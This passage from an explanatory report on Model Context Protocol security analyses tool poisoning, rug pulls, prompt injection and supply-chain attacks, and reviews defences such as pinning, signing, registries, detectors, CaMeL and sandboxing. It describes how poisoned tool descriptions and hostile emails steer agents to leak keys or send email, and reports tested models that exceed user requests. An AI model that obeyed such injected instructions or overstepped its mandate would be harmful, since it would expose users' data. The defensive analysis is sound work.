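deepset did promise to make its documentation clearer. Good documentation already exists elsewhere. CrewAI, which makes another of the frameworks in the study, warns that a malicious server can affect an agent as soon as the agent lists its tools, even if it never uses any of them. CrewAI's remedy is to connect only to servers the developer fully trusts, after asking who runs them, what their tools can do and what data they handle. These are sensible questions, but Cyberhaven's customers could have answered all of them correctly about its extension on 24 December 2024 and still received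 the malicious version the next day.

A large company can do more to establish trust than somebody who installs a server at home to manage their calendar, because it has staff to do the work. Microsoft's internal IT organisation, for example, describes a policy of using trusted servers and keeping an up-to-date catalogue of them.

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that developers at every layer, including model makers, assign responsibility for defence to another layer. The replies to their reports don't support the claim about model makers, because the researchers sent none of them a report. They also interpret LangChain's reply as making model makers responsible, but LangChain doesn't say that in the quoted text. They have better support for observing that no framework had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions, and that no model maker guarantees resistance to injection.

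Server makers also limit what they take responsibility for. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* warns users about rug pulls and tool shadowing but excludes weaknesses in the underlying AI model from the company's responsibilities. This is reasonable, since HashiCorp doesn't choose the model its customers use.

The MCP specification leaves much of the security work to applications. The November 2025 version tells them to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and to get the user's consent before calling any tool. Model Context Protocol (2025) calls these "key principles" but doesn't specify how an application should decide which servers to trust. The NSA criticises MCP's original design more broadly as "flexible and underspecified".

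Applications are the best place for the main checks. An application has a list of the servers the user has connected, receives every description before the model does, and controls what appears in the approval dialog. A framework handles much of the same information, but its developers don't know what the finished product is for. A model maker doesn't know which servers the user approved or what their descriptions previously contained.

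## Supply-chain defences applied to tools and text

An application receives every tool description before the model does, so it can store a hash of the version the user approved and compare it with any description the server sends later. Developers have long pinned software packages this way. They also sign packages, record how they built them and rely on public registries to remove malicious ones. These defences all work on tools to some extent, but they are much less effective against hostile emails and web pages.

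### What exactly to pin

Pinning a tool by its hash protects only the content that was hashed. An application that hashed only a tool's main description would miss hostile text added to the description of an input field, where Shaikh and Montaruli put it in some of their tests.

Local servers also have code to pin. Kan and colleagues recommend hashing a tool's code together with its dependencies, in the exact versions the installer chose. Hashing only a package's own files isn't enough, because the malware in the Mastra attack was in a dependency.

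| What the application hashes | Changes it detects | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The main description | A rewritten description, as in the WhatsApp experiment | Hostile text in a field's description, and any new code |
| The whole tool definition | Any change to what the model reads about the tool before calling it | New code, and hostile text in the tool's results |
| A local server's package | New code in the package, and new descriptions stored there | New versions of its dependencies |
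| The package and its exact dependencies | New code in any of the installed software | Anything the server downloads while it runs |

Only the first two rows can apply to a remote server, because the user never receives its code. The server's operator could start adding a hidden recipient to emails, as `postmark-mcp` did, and the hash would still match.

The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol specification made tool definitions easier to pin, though apparently by accident. A server must no longer give different tool lists to different connections, and it should return its tools in the same order each time. The stated reason for the fixed order is caching, which means keeping a copy of the list to avoid fetching it again. Caching does not pin the definitions, because when the copy expires, an application fetches a new list and can use it without comparing it with the old one.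 In the specification's example, the copy expires after five minutes.

The tool list may still depend on what the user has authorised, so someone who grants a server more access may see new tools for legitimate reasons. An application that hashes each tool separately can keep using the old tools and ask only about the new ones, whereas a single hash of the whole list would show only that something had changed.

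A company can also pin definitions centrally. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports that Microsoft advises companies offering remote servers to keep a registry of pinned tool definitions and raise an alert when one changes. If a server sent one employee a poisoned description from the start, pins stored only on that employee's computer would include no earlier version for comparison, but the company's registry might.

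Invariant Labs' addition tool would pass all of these checks, because it was hostile from the start.

Emails and web pages can't usefully be pinned, because people want agents to read new ones. Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` probably don't change very often, so a coding agent could hash the version a user approved and ask again if it changed. This would have flagged the unfamiliar file in the Downloads folder, provided the agent treated a new file as a change. The user would still have had to notice the hostile instruction among what looked like ordinary engineering guidelines.

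### Sigstore: who signed it

Pinning detects that something has changed but doesn't identify who changed it, so digital signatures are used for that. The signer creates signatures with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. Keeping a private key safe for years is difficult, and users need a reliable way to find out which public key belongs to whom.

Sigstore is a free signing service for open-source software that avoids long-lived keys. Signing a package works like this:

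1. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for instance at GitHub or Google. In an automated build, the build system identifies itself instead.
2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one to Sigstore, along with proof of the login.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate stating that this key belongs to this identity. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
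4. The program signs a hash of the package and throws the private key away.
5. The program records the signature in a public log that allows additions but no changes or deletions.

A user's computer can then check that the package matches the signed hash, that the certificate names the expected publisher, and that the package was signed before the certificate expired. Publishers can also use the public log to discover signatures that someone else made in their name.

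The developer who copied Postmark's server could have signed `postmark-mcp` under their own account, and the signature would have been valid. A check would have exposed the copy only if the user, or the user's software, had known to expect Postmark's signature. An attacker who takes over the publisher's account, or the build system that signs for it, can produce a valid signature with the expected name.

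### SLSA: how somebody built it

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for provenance attestations, which Mastra's malicious releases lacked. It complements Sigstore, which can sign them. Suppose a developer keeps the code of an MCP server on GitHub and wants users to know that the published package came from that code:

1. The developer asks a hosted build service to build a particular version of the code.
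2. The service fetches the code, builds the package and calculates its hash.
3. The service writes a record containing the hash, the address and version of the source code, and the build process it used. It then signs the record.
4. Before installing the package, a user's computer checks the signature and compares the record with what it expects, such as the project's real repository.

SLSA has several levels of assurance for builds. Level 1 requires a record of the build, but the developer could have written anything in it. At level 2, a hosted service produces and signs the record. Level 3 adds protections within the service, so that one build can't interfere with another and the instructions for a build can't access the signing key.

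For a local MCP server whose descriptions are part of its code, such a record connects the text the model reads to a public version of the source. Anyone who suspects the tool can look up when its description changed and which account changed it. This makes it harder to slip hostile text into a release that isn't in the repository, as the XZ attacker did with code. It doesn't stop an author from publishing a poisoned description openly in the repository, where users may not read it. Kan and colleagues point out that an update signed by the real maintainer can pass every check of its origin and still be malicious.

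Remote servers are harder to verify. Even if the operator publishes the source code and a valid build record, the user has no package to compare with them. The operator could show everyone the record for one program while running another.

Signatures protect even less against injected content. Mail services commonly sign outgoing email on behalf of the sender's domain, so an attacker who writes from their own domain also gets a valid signature. GitHub already shows which account posted an issue. This would help a user who wanted their agent to read issues only from project members, but many maintainers want bug reports from strangers.

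### ETDI: signing the definition itself

A package signature covers a whole file, and the tool's description is only a small part of it. In *ETDI* (the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface), Bhatt, Narajala and Habler propose signing the definition directly, which would also work for remote servers.

The tool's provider puts the name, description, input and output schemas, version number and required permissions into one definition and signs it with a private key. Any change to the definition requires a new version and a new signature. Applications get the matching public key from a trusted source, such as a key registry or a list that comes with the application.

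When a server sends a definition, the application goes through these checks:

1. It verifies the signature. If the signature is missing or wrong, the application can hide the tool, warn the user or block it.
2. It looks up the version that the user approved earlier. If the tool or the version is new, it asks for approval.
3. If the version number is the same, it compares the hashes. A difference means that somebody has changed the definition without giving it a new number.
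4. If the user approves, it stores the new version number, hash and permissions.

At step 3, the proposed procedure logs the change as tampering but still lets the user approve it. Rejecting the definition would be safer, since the proposal's own rules forbid such a change. The definition has already passed the signature check by then, so whoever made the change has the provider's private key, and most users cannot tell whether that person is the provider or a thief. The proposal also leaves applications to decide what to do when a server offers an older version than the one the user approved.

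Bhatt, Narajala and Habler present ETDI as a defence against tool poisoning, but they use the term to mean impersonation. In their example, a malicious tool called "SecureDocs Scanner" copies the name and description of a trusted company's product. A signature defeats this because the attacker doesn't have the company's key. An attacker publishing Invariant Labs' addition tool wouldn't need to impersonate anyone. They could sign the poisoned description with their own key, and the application would correctly identify them as its author.

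ETDI's protection against rug pulls is better, at least for text. If Cursor had used it in the WhatsApp experiment, the rewritten description of the fact-of-the-day tool would have triggered a new approval request. A user who read the new text carefully might have refused.

Changes in code are harder to detect. The proposal describes a wallpaper tool that later starts searching the user's Documents folder for financial files and uploading them. To catch hidden changes, it suggests including a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests the tool accepts and the responses it returns. But the wallpaper tool could search the folder without changing its contract, so the hash would stay the same.

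The proposal's other component, a policy engine, would deal with that example more directly. This program would use a company's access rules to decide whether to allow each action, based on factors such as the time, the user and the tool's previous actions. It could let a wallpaper tool change the desktop background but stop it from reading documents. This only works if the tool runs somewhere the engine can enforce the rules.

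### What the MCP specification requires

None of this is part of the standard. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists everything new in the July release, and no item concerns signing or pinning tool definitions. The rules that bear most closely on trust in tools are these:

| Matter | What the July 2026 specification says | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that describe a tool's behaviour | Applications treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Required |
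| Changes to the tool list | A server that supports change notices sends them to applications that have asked for them | Recommended |
| Confirmation | A person can refuse a tool call | Recommended |
| Inputs | Applications show them to the user before the call | Recommended |
| Results | Applications check them before passing them to the model | Recommended |
| Two servers with the same tool name | Applications tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix | Recommended |
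| Which servers to trust | No method given | Left to applications |
| Approval of a changed definition | No rule | Left to applications |

The rule about labels exists because a label may be false. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's post on labels, a server marks a tool as read-only and deletes files anyway. When these labels were first discussed, one of MCP's creators questioned how an application could use information it couldn't trust.

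The specification does require applications to reject some tool definitions. A remote server can have the application copy certain inputs into a web request's header, and the application must reject the tool if the header name breaks the formatting rules, even by containing a stray space. The specification doesn't require applications to reject a tool whose description contains instructions for the model to collect private keys.

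MCP's designers have put far more work into logins. Dhamsania notes that the protocol launched in November 2024 with no authorisation framework and that every version since has added or tightened rules. Since July 2026, for example, applications must not reuse login details issued by one authorisation server with another. These rules make it harder to steal or misuse access, but a malicious server can follow all of them and still send poisoned descriptions.

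The July release also removed the opening exchange of messages that set up a session between an application and a server. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that companies now have to inspect every call, not just the start of a session. The same reasoning applies to pinning, so an application should check tool definitions against the pinned ones every time it fetches the tool list.

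The Model Context Protocol security guide has stricter rules for local servers. An application that offers one-click installation must show the user the exact, complete command it will run and get explicit approval. This would expose a crude attack hidden in the command. But a command that installs the latest version of a package looks the same before and after the package becomes malicious. The guide has no section on poisoned descriptions or rug pulls.

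This seems unlikely to change soon. The next release is due on 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated in November. The roadmap doesn't list signing or pinning tool definitions as priorities, and proposals outside its priorities wait longer. One priority might even complicate pinning. The maintainers want servers to reveal their tools as an agent needs them, so a user might approve a server before the application has received all its tool descriptions.

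### What the official registry checks

A registry can examine software once for everyone who uses it. The official MCP registry, still in preview in late 2026, lists servers but doesn't host them, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. The servers are either packages on npm and similar sites or remote services.

The registry's main check is on names. A publisher must prove control of a GitHub account or web domain, which then forms part of the server's name. Publishers must also show that they control the packages they list, which must come from trusted public registries, according to Glama's *Official MCP Registry server.json Requirements* (2026), a copy of the official rules.

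These checks would have made the imitation of Postmark's server easier to spot. If the developer had listed `postmark-mcp` in the official registry, its full name would have included the developer's own GitHub account or domain, not Postmark's. But anyone who found the package directly on npm would not have seen that name.

Some servers come as container images, which bundle a program with the other software it needs. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* explains that a registry entry can identify an image by its digest, a hash of its contents. This pins the image. The publisher can also use an ordinary version tag, but a tag can later point to a different image.

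The registry leaves security scanning of code to npm and other package registries, and relies on the marketplaces that copy its listings to add further checks. The gap is widest for remote servers, which may have no public package for npm to scan, so their users depend on the marketplace's checks. A scan for malicious code could also miss a poisoned description in a local package, because the description is just text that the program sends to the application. Marketplaces that add their own scans will face the limits that Shaikh and Montaruli and Kan and colleagues found, such as failing to detect concealed code or hostile wording that matches no pattern.

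The Model Context Protocol project said in August 2026 that its maintainers were also working on Server Cards, which would let people examine a server without connecting to it. The cards could make admission review safer and easier to automate. A dishonest operator could presumably still publish a harmless card and send users different descriptions, so an application would have to compare the two.

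### Removal and revocation

The official MCP registry removes malware, illegal content, spam and servers that don't work, but it doesn't remove servers for having security vulnerabilities. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", because the project has few people to do the work. The policy doesn't mention poisoned descriptions. They might count as malware, but a moderator would have to connect to the server to see them.

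When the maintainers remove a server, they change its status to "deleted" and normally leave the rest of its entry readable. The project expects marketplaces to copy the registry about once an hour. Marketplaces can pick up the change the next time they do so, and may then remove the server from their own lists.

None of this affects copies already installed. After the developer deleted `postmark-mcp` from npm, existing installations kept copying emails. An application could protect its users by checking the status of each installed server and refusing to start any marked "deleted". The registry's designers don't intend applications to consult it directly, so an application would have to get the status through a marketplace.

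A company can also revoke a server's access to its accounts, which works even when it can't remove the server. Dhamsania recommends short-lived access tokens with narrow permissions and advises against servers that load a token once at startup and keep it in memory. If a token expires after an hour, a malicious server can still do damage during that hour, but a forgotten connection won't expose the company's email for years.

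The closest equivalent to removal for hostile web pages is a blocklist like the ones browsers use for phishing sites, which an agent's web tool could also check. Blocking a whole site wouldn't have been practical against Invariant Labs' malicious issue, because it was on GitHub.

### Where the published defences are

Companies and researchers have filled some of the gaps in the specification. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 defences with 49 attacks on MCP systems. It counted an attack as covered if a defence was in a position to detect, block or limit it, but did not test how often the defence would succeed.

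Tool poisoning is one of the best-covered attacks by number of defences, since 11 of the 13 address it. Most defences either scan tools before use or monitor them while they run. Only two examine how the model chooses which tool to call and what inputs to give it, even though altering those inputs was the most successful kind of attack in MCPTox.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues also assigned each attack to the part of the system that could first stop it, which for tool poisoning was registries and the supply chain. But the official registry doesn't store or scan tool descriptions, so much of the protection they found comes from separate products that a company or user has to choose and install. Someone who adds a server at home with default settings may have none of that protection.

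The paper uses a rug pull as its main illustration of why a system needs several layers of defence, because a registry can approve a harmless tool that changes its behaviour later. But none of the 49 rows in the detailed comparison is for rug pulls, so the comparison doesn't show how many defences address them. At least one does, since the paper describes MCP-Scan as a program that pins trusted tools.

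The paper's percentages also warrant caution. A summary table lists a product called ToolHive as covering all the registry and supply-chain attacks, but the detailed table shows that ToolHive doesn't cover tool poisoning, which is one of those attacks. According to the text, only one product protects the connection between applications and servers, but the summary table lists three.

The broader finding, that developers have focused more on inspecting tools than on the application that connects them, is more believable. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend stronger checks in that application, including limits on what each tool may do and records of what it did. They also recommend better control of updates.

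## Prompt-injection defences applied to hostile tools and packages

Most defences against prompt injection are designed for agents whose tools are trustworthy but can deliver hostile text from elsewhere, such as an email or a web page. Tool poisoning breaks this assumption because the hostile text comes from the tool's author. Trojaned plugins and compromised packages may contain no hostile text.

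### Training models to resist

AI companies train their models to give less weight to instructions in outside content. This training can help against malicious instructions in anything a model reads, including tool descriptions, and many agents have little other protection. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that the applications it tested accepted tool metadata without checks, so whether an attack succeeded depended mainly on the model.

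*Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test in which 13 frontier models faced 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection. Every model complied with some of them, and attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. On another benchmark, the rates for six frontier models ranged from 13% to 43%.

A rate of 0.5% is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, about 140 of them would give an even chance of at least one success. A poisoned description gets a new attempt in every session of every user who has connected the tool. (Repeated copies of the same text aren't really independent attempts, so the true number could be much higher.)

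Training a model to resist prompt injection can also make it more likely to do things the user did not ask for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version of it trained this way. The user asked an email assistant only to read and summarise messages, some of which falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. The original model replied to 54.0% of the messages with this claim, and SecAlign replied to 88.2%. Both models replied almost as often when the email made no such claim, so the main problem was that they went beyond the user's request, rather than that the false claim misled them.

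Neither SecAlign nor the original model sent anything when tested on 4,300 injections of a more familiar kind. But when the user asked for warnings about suspicious content, SecAlign flagged only 54.6% of the injections, compared with 89.8% for the original. These results are for one open model and may not apply to newer commercial ones.

Training a model to resist injected instructions is harder for tool descriptions than for emails, because the model has to follow the descriptions to use the tools. Training also can't protect against malicious code the model never sees, such as the line added to `postmark-mcp`.

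### Detectors

A detector is a separate program that looks for attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, a detector, on 8,400 emails, half of which claimed that the assistant had permission to act. They measured how often each version rated a randomly chosen email with such a claim as more suspicious than one without. The two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5.

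The test was hard for the detectors because they were given only the email, with no information about what the user had authorised. But a filter that reads a tool's description has much the same limitation, since it can't determine whether the tool needs the files it requests. That may be why the filters Liu and colleagues tested did so little against poisoned descriptions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindGuard*, looked inside the model instead. As a model writes each word, internal values called attention indicate how strongly it is drawing on each part of the earlier text. When the model writes a tool call, MindGuard uses these values to estimate the influence of the user's request and of each tool's description. For every tool that the model is *not* calling, it then calculates a ratio:

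influence of the uncalled tool's description ÷ (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool's description)

If the ratio exceeds a set limit, MindGuard treats the call as poisoned and identifies the uncalled tool as the source. In Invariant Labs' email experiment, for example, the addition tool's description should have had an unusually strong influence on the call to the email tool.

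The researchers tested MindGuard on five open models with cases from MCPTox. Its accuracy ranged from 89.0% to 98.8%, but this overstates its performance because most of the calls were normal. For one model, Qwen3-8b, a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right about 92% of the time. On the same model, with a strict limit, MindGuard caught 62 of 68 poisoned calls and raised about seven false alarms in 744 normal ones. It raised none in 479 calls made with no poisoned description in the context.

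MindGuard needs access to the model's attention, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide to outside developers, so those companies would have to run it themselves. The researchers argue that an attacker would struggle to influence the model without leaving a trace in its attention, but they acknowledge that they haven't proved this.

MindGuard also treats a tool's influence on calls to itself as normal. In the original addition-tool attack, it might have raised an alarm when the agent read the private key, but probably not when the agent put the key into the addition tool's spare field. The MindGuard paper excludes attacks that run the malicious tool, on the assumption that ordinary permission systems will catch them. That assumption is too optimistic, because `postmark-mcp` stole emails with the same permission it needed to send them.

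### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL takes a different approach, which is to keep hostile text away from the model that decides what to do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe a design with two models. Suppose the owner of a small company asks the assistant to summarise a customer's latest email and send the summary to the sales manager:

1. A planning model reads the owner's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has it summarised and sends the summary to the manager.
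2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes the summary.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the company's security policies. It keeps a record of where each piece of data came from, so a policy can require, for instance, that the recipient's address came from the user.

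If the customer's email contains instructions to forward the company's quotations, the second model may follow them, but it can't send anything. The sequence of tool calls was fixed before the model read the email, so the worst it can do is write a misleading summary.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which several agents work together, and measured an attack success rate of 12.9% without it and 0.2% with it. They switched off the security policies, so the low rate came from the separation alone.

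The researchers also found a way around CaMeL. In one test, a coordinating agent included data from a database in a written request to a second agent. The second agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, including a hostile instruction hidden in the data, and sent job applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent used CaMeL correctly, but the data lost its "untrusted" label between them. When the researchers sent instructions and data through separate channels, the attack success rate fell to 0.0%.

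Planning everything in advance makes some tasks harder. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. For these agents, the planning model has to prepare for pop-ups and error messages it will never see. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could also influence which of the prepared steps the agent took, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the plan said to click.

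### Why CaMeL doesn't stop poisoned descriptions

In step 1, the planning model reads the tool descriptions, which Peters-Gill and colleagues count among the "trusted information" that may determine the plan. A hostile description therefore reaches the one model that CaMeL is meant to protect.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe an example in which CaMeL enforces a policy that email recipients must come from the user. The planning model reads a poisoned tool description that directs email to the attacker, and writes the attacker's address into its program. CaMeL labels anything the planning model writes as coming from the user, because it assumes the model has read only trusted text. The address therefore passes the check, and the email goes to the attacker.

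This argument is based on CaMeL's design. The experiments didn't include CaMeL, so they don't show how often such an attack would succeed. A well-trained planning model might refuse to follow the description, but the protection would then come from the model's training, which CaMeL was supposed to make less important.

One suggested defence is to use MindGuard to trace where the address came from. A company could perhaps get some of the same benefit more simply by accepting only addresses that appear in the user's own words or contact list. It could also write its own tool descriptions, so that the planning model never reads descriptions written by strangers.

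None of these measures would have stopped `postmark-mcp`, because CaMeL checks the inputs to a tool call and those were correct.

### Separating tools from each other

In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five existing defences against tool shadowing. In simulated banking, travel and office tasks, they poisoned about 40% of the tools, usually ones the agent rarely used, to make it misuse other tools. The defences ranged from a simple warning in the agent's instructions to systems that restrict its tool calls. They reduced the attack success rate but left it relatively high. The researchers tailored some of the hostile text to two of the defences, Progent and DRIFT, so the test was harder for those two.

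One explanation for the poor results is how long the hostile text stays in the model's context. Defences against prompt injection typically check for attacks after a tool returns output, but a poisoned tool description is in the context from the start and can affect every decision.

The Tool-Guard defence checks each proposed tool call before it runs. A model that isn't given the tool descriptions assesses whether the call fits the user's request, and whether details such as account numbers came from the user or from earlier results. If the call fails this check, Tool-Guard puts the tool being called on a separate list, and the agent plans its next step twice, once with each list. If a weather tool's description has been steering the agent towards sending money, the agent can then consider the payment tool without that description in its context.

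On GPT-4o mini, Tool-Guard reduced the attack success rate from 10.3% to zero. When the researchers repeatedly rewrote the hostile text with an automated method to make it more effective, attacks succeeded 15.5% of the time without Tool-Guard and 2.1% with it. Tasks took about 3.7 times as long with Tool-Guard.

The check seems to provide most of the security. Without the separate lists, attacks still rarely succeeded, but the agent completed only 26.8% of its tasks under attack, compared with 58.8% for the full system. The lists let the agent keep using a legitimate tool after an attempt to misuse it through a malicious one.

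Tool-Guard is less suited to hostile emails because it accepts details from earlier tool results. An attacker's address in an email could pass that part of the check, though the call might still fail because it doesn't fit the request.

### What an approval shows

Users may have to approve a server when they connect it and then approve each tool call, but they can judge only what the application shows them.

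MCP doesn't require the screen where a user approves a tool to show the same text the model receives. Rashidi (2026) put hostile text into tool metadata in eight ways and passed it through a real MCP client, using servers built with three independent software libraries. The text reached the model's context every time. In one of the eight cases, the text didn't appear on the simulated approval screen and got past a simple filter. MCP didn't require a new approval in any case, even when the tool's definition changed after the user had approved it.

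The study measured whether hostile text reaches the model but did not test whether the model obeys it. Instructions in invisible characters failed every time in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, so hiding text from people may also make it less effective on models. Rashidi recommends that approval screens show exactly what the model will receive. This would be a clear improvement, but somebody would still have to read the screen and recognise the problem.

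Having users approve each tool call can work against hostile emails and poisoned tool descriptions if the approval screen shows the whole input. It would not have exposed `postmark-mcp`, and Cyberhaven's customers and Mastra's users had no tool call to approve.

People also stop reading approval requests if they get too many. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) propose that agents read public or non-sensitive data freely, ask for a quick confirmation before some changes to the user's own files, and get stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. This sounds sensible, but they don't test whether people would read the remaining requests more carefully.

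### Can an agent ever tell the difference?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that separating instructions from data can't solve prompt injection, even if it works perfectly. Their example is an email in which the sender asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The statement about the approval is a claim, not an instruction, and the right response depends on whether it is true. An agent that ignores all such claims will be safe from forged approvals but will also ignore real ones.

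The proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can. The approval for a refund is real in one and forged by an attacker in the other. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must pay the refund with the same probability, *p*. It therefore wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly pays the attacker with probability *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other.

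The proof is sound, but it applies only where the agent cannot tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show such pairs of situations will always exist. The agent could, for example, ask the head of department or require a digital signature. The two researchers write that defences aren't "futile", but they expect attackers to keep finding claims that nobody has arranged to check.

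Their experiments support part of this. They had one model write emails to trick an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, revising them after each failure. The attacking model succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, whereas the ready-made emails from their earlier test had fooled the same assistant less than 1% of the time. Its first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 63.3% of the time. The attacking model knew the assistant's instructions and could try up to 45 times per scenario, which is more help than many real attackers would have.

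In another of their experiments, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of scenarios, but in none when the user had stated in advance that messages to outsiders needed approval. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%. Agents can therefore avoid many of these mistakes if given a clear rule, even if no rule covers every case.

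The argument also applies to tool descriptions. A description might include the claim that company policy requires a copy of every email to go to a certain address, and at some companies this could be true. But an application could completely prevent tool descriptions from affecting where email goes and lose very little, because hardly anyone needs an addition tool to do that. Refusing to believe emails would be much more limiting, since an assistant that handles refunds has to act on what strangers tell it.

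With malicious code, the agent has no decision to make, but a person reviewing the code can face a similar problem. A line that copies emails to another address might be stealing them or archiving them at the customer's request.

### Limiting the damage

If nobody can reliably recognise every attack, defenders can still limit what a successful one can do. *Bounded Agents* tests its limits by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the injection had already succeeded. This is also a good test for tool poisoning, because the result doesn't depend on whether the malicious instruction came from an email or a tool description.

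The NSA's 2026 guidance on MCP relies heavily on such limits. It recommends that organisations:

- run each tool in a sandbox and deny it any files or networks it doesn't need
- keep tools that handle public data apart from those that handle sensitive data
- send outgoing connections through a filter that allows only specific addresses
- record every tool call, with its exact inputs

The NSA also suggests signing MCP messages, but this doesn't stop a dishonest server from signing a poisoned description. Another recommendation is to use local servers for private data. This keeps the data away from a remote operator but puts the server's code on the organisation's own computers, so it is only safe with the sandbox.

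Limits of this kind would have helped against all four types of attack, though unevenly:

| Case | A limit that would probably have helped | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Addition tool (tool poisoning) | Keeping the agent out of the folder with login keys | Other files that the agent needs for its work |
| GitHub issue (indirect prompt injection) | Giving the agent access to one repository | Tasks that really do need a private repository and a public one |
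| Cyberhaven's extension (trojaned plugin) | Blocking connections to unknown servers | Employees need to visit new websites, so the filter would have to be loose |
| Mastra (supply-chain attack) | Installing packages in a sandbox with no login keys and few outside connections | Any keys that the software needs in order to run |

The Cyberhaven case also shows that attackers can compromise security products. The NSA suggests software that prevents data leaks as an alternative to filtering connections, and Cyberhaven sells that kind of software.

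Limits work best when a tool has a narrow job, like the text cleaner in Kan and colleagues' experiment. A mail tool has to send private information to other people, and Tallam and Miller point out that a sandbox that permits email also lets an agent email the wrong person.

A company can restrict who its tools can send data to. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) added such checks to email, document and cryptocurrency servers. In one case they traced, an attacker's address hidden in an image had reached the tool that sends data out, and the improved server blocked it. They also report that their score for remaining risk fell from 15.31 to 6.09. The score is based on the tools' features and safeguards, so this drop doesn't mean that attacks became 60% less successful.

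These checks can stop a hostile email or another tool's description from misusing a legitimate mail tool, but they run on the tool's own server, so the developer of `postmark-mcp` could have left them out. Filtering the server's connections wouldn't have helped either, because the genuine email and the hidden copy both went out through Postmark. Only a check made after the server's code had run, such as one at Postmark, could have found the extra recipient.
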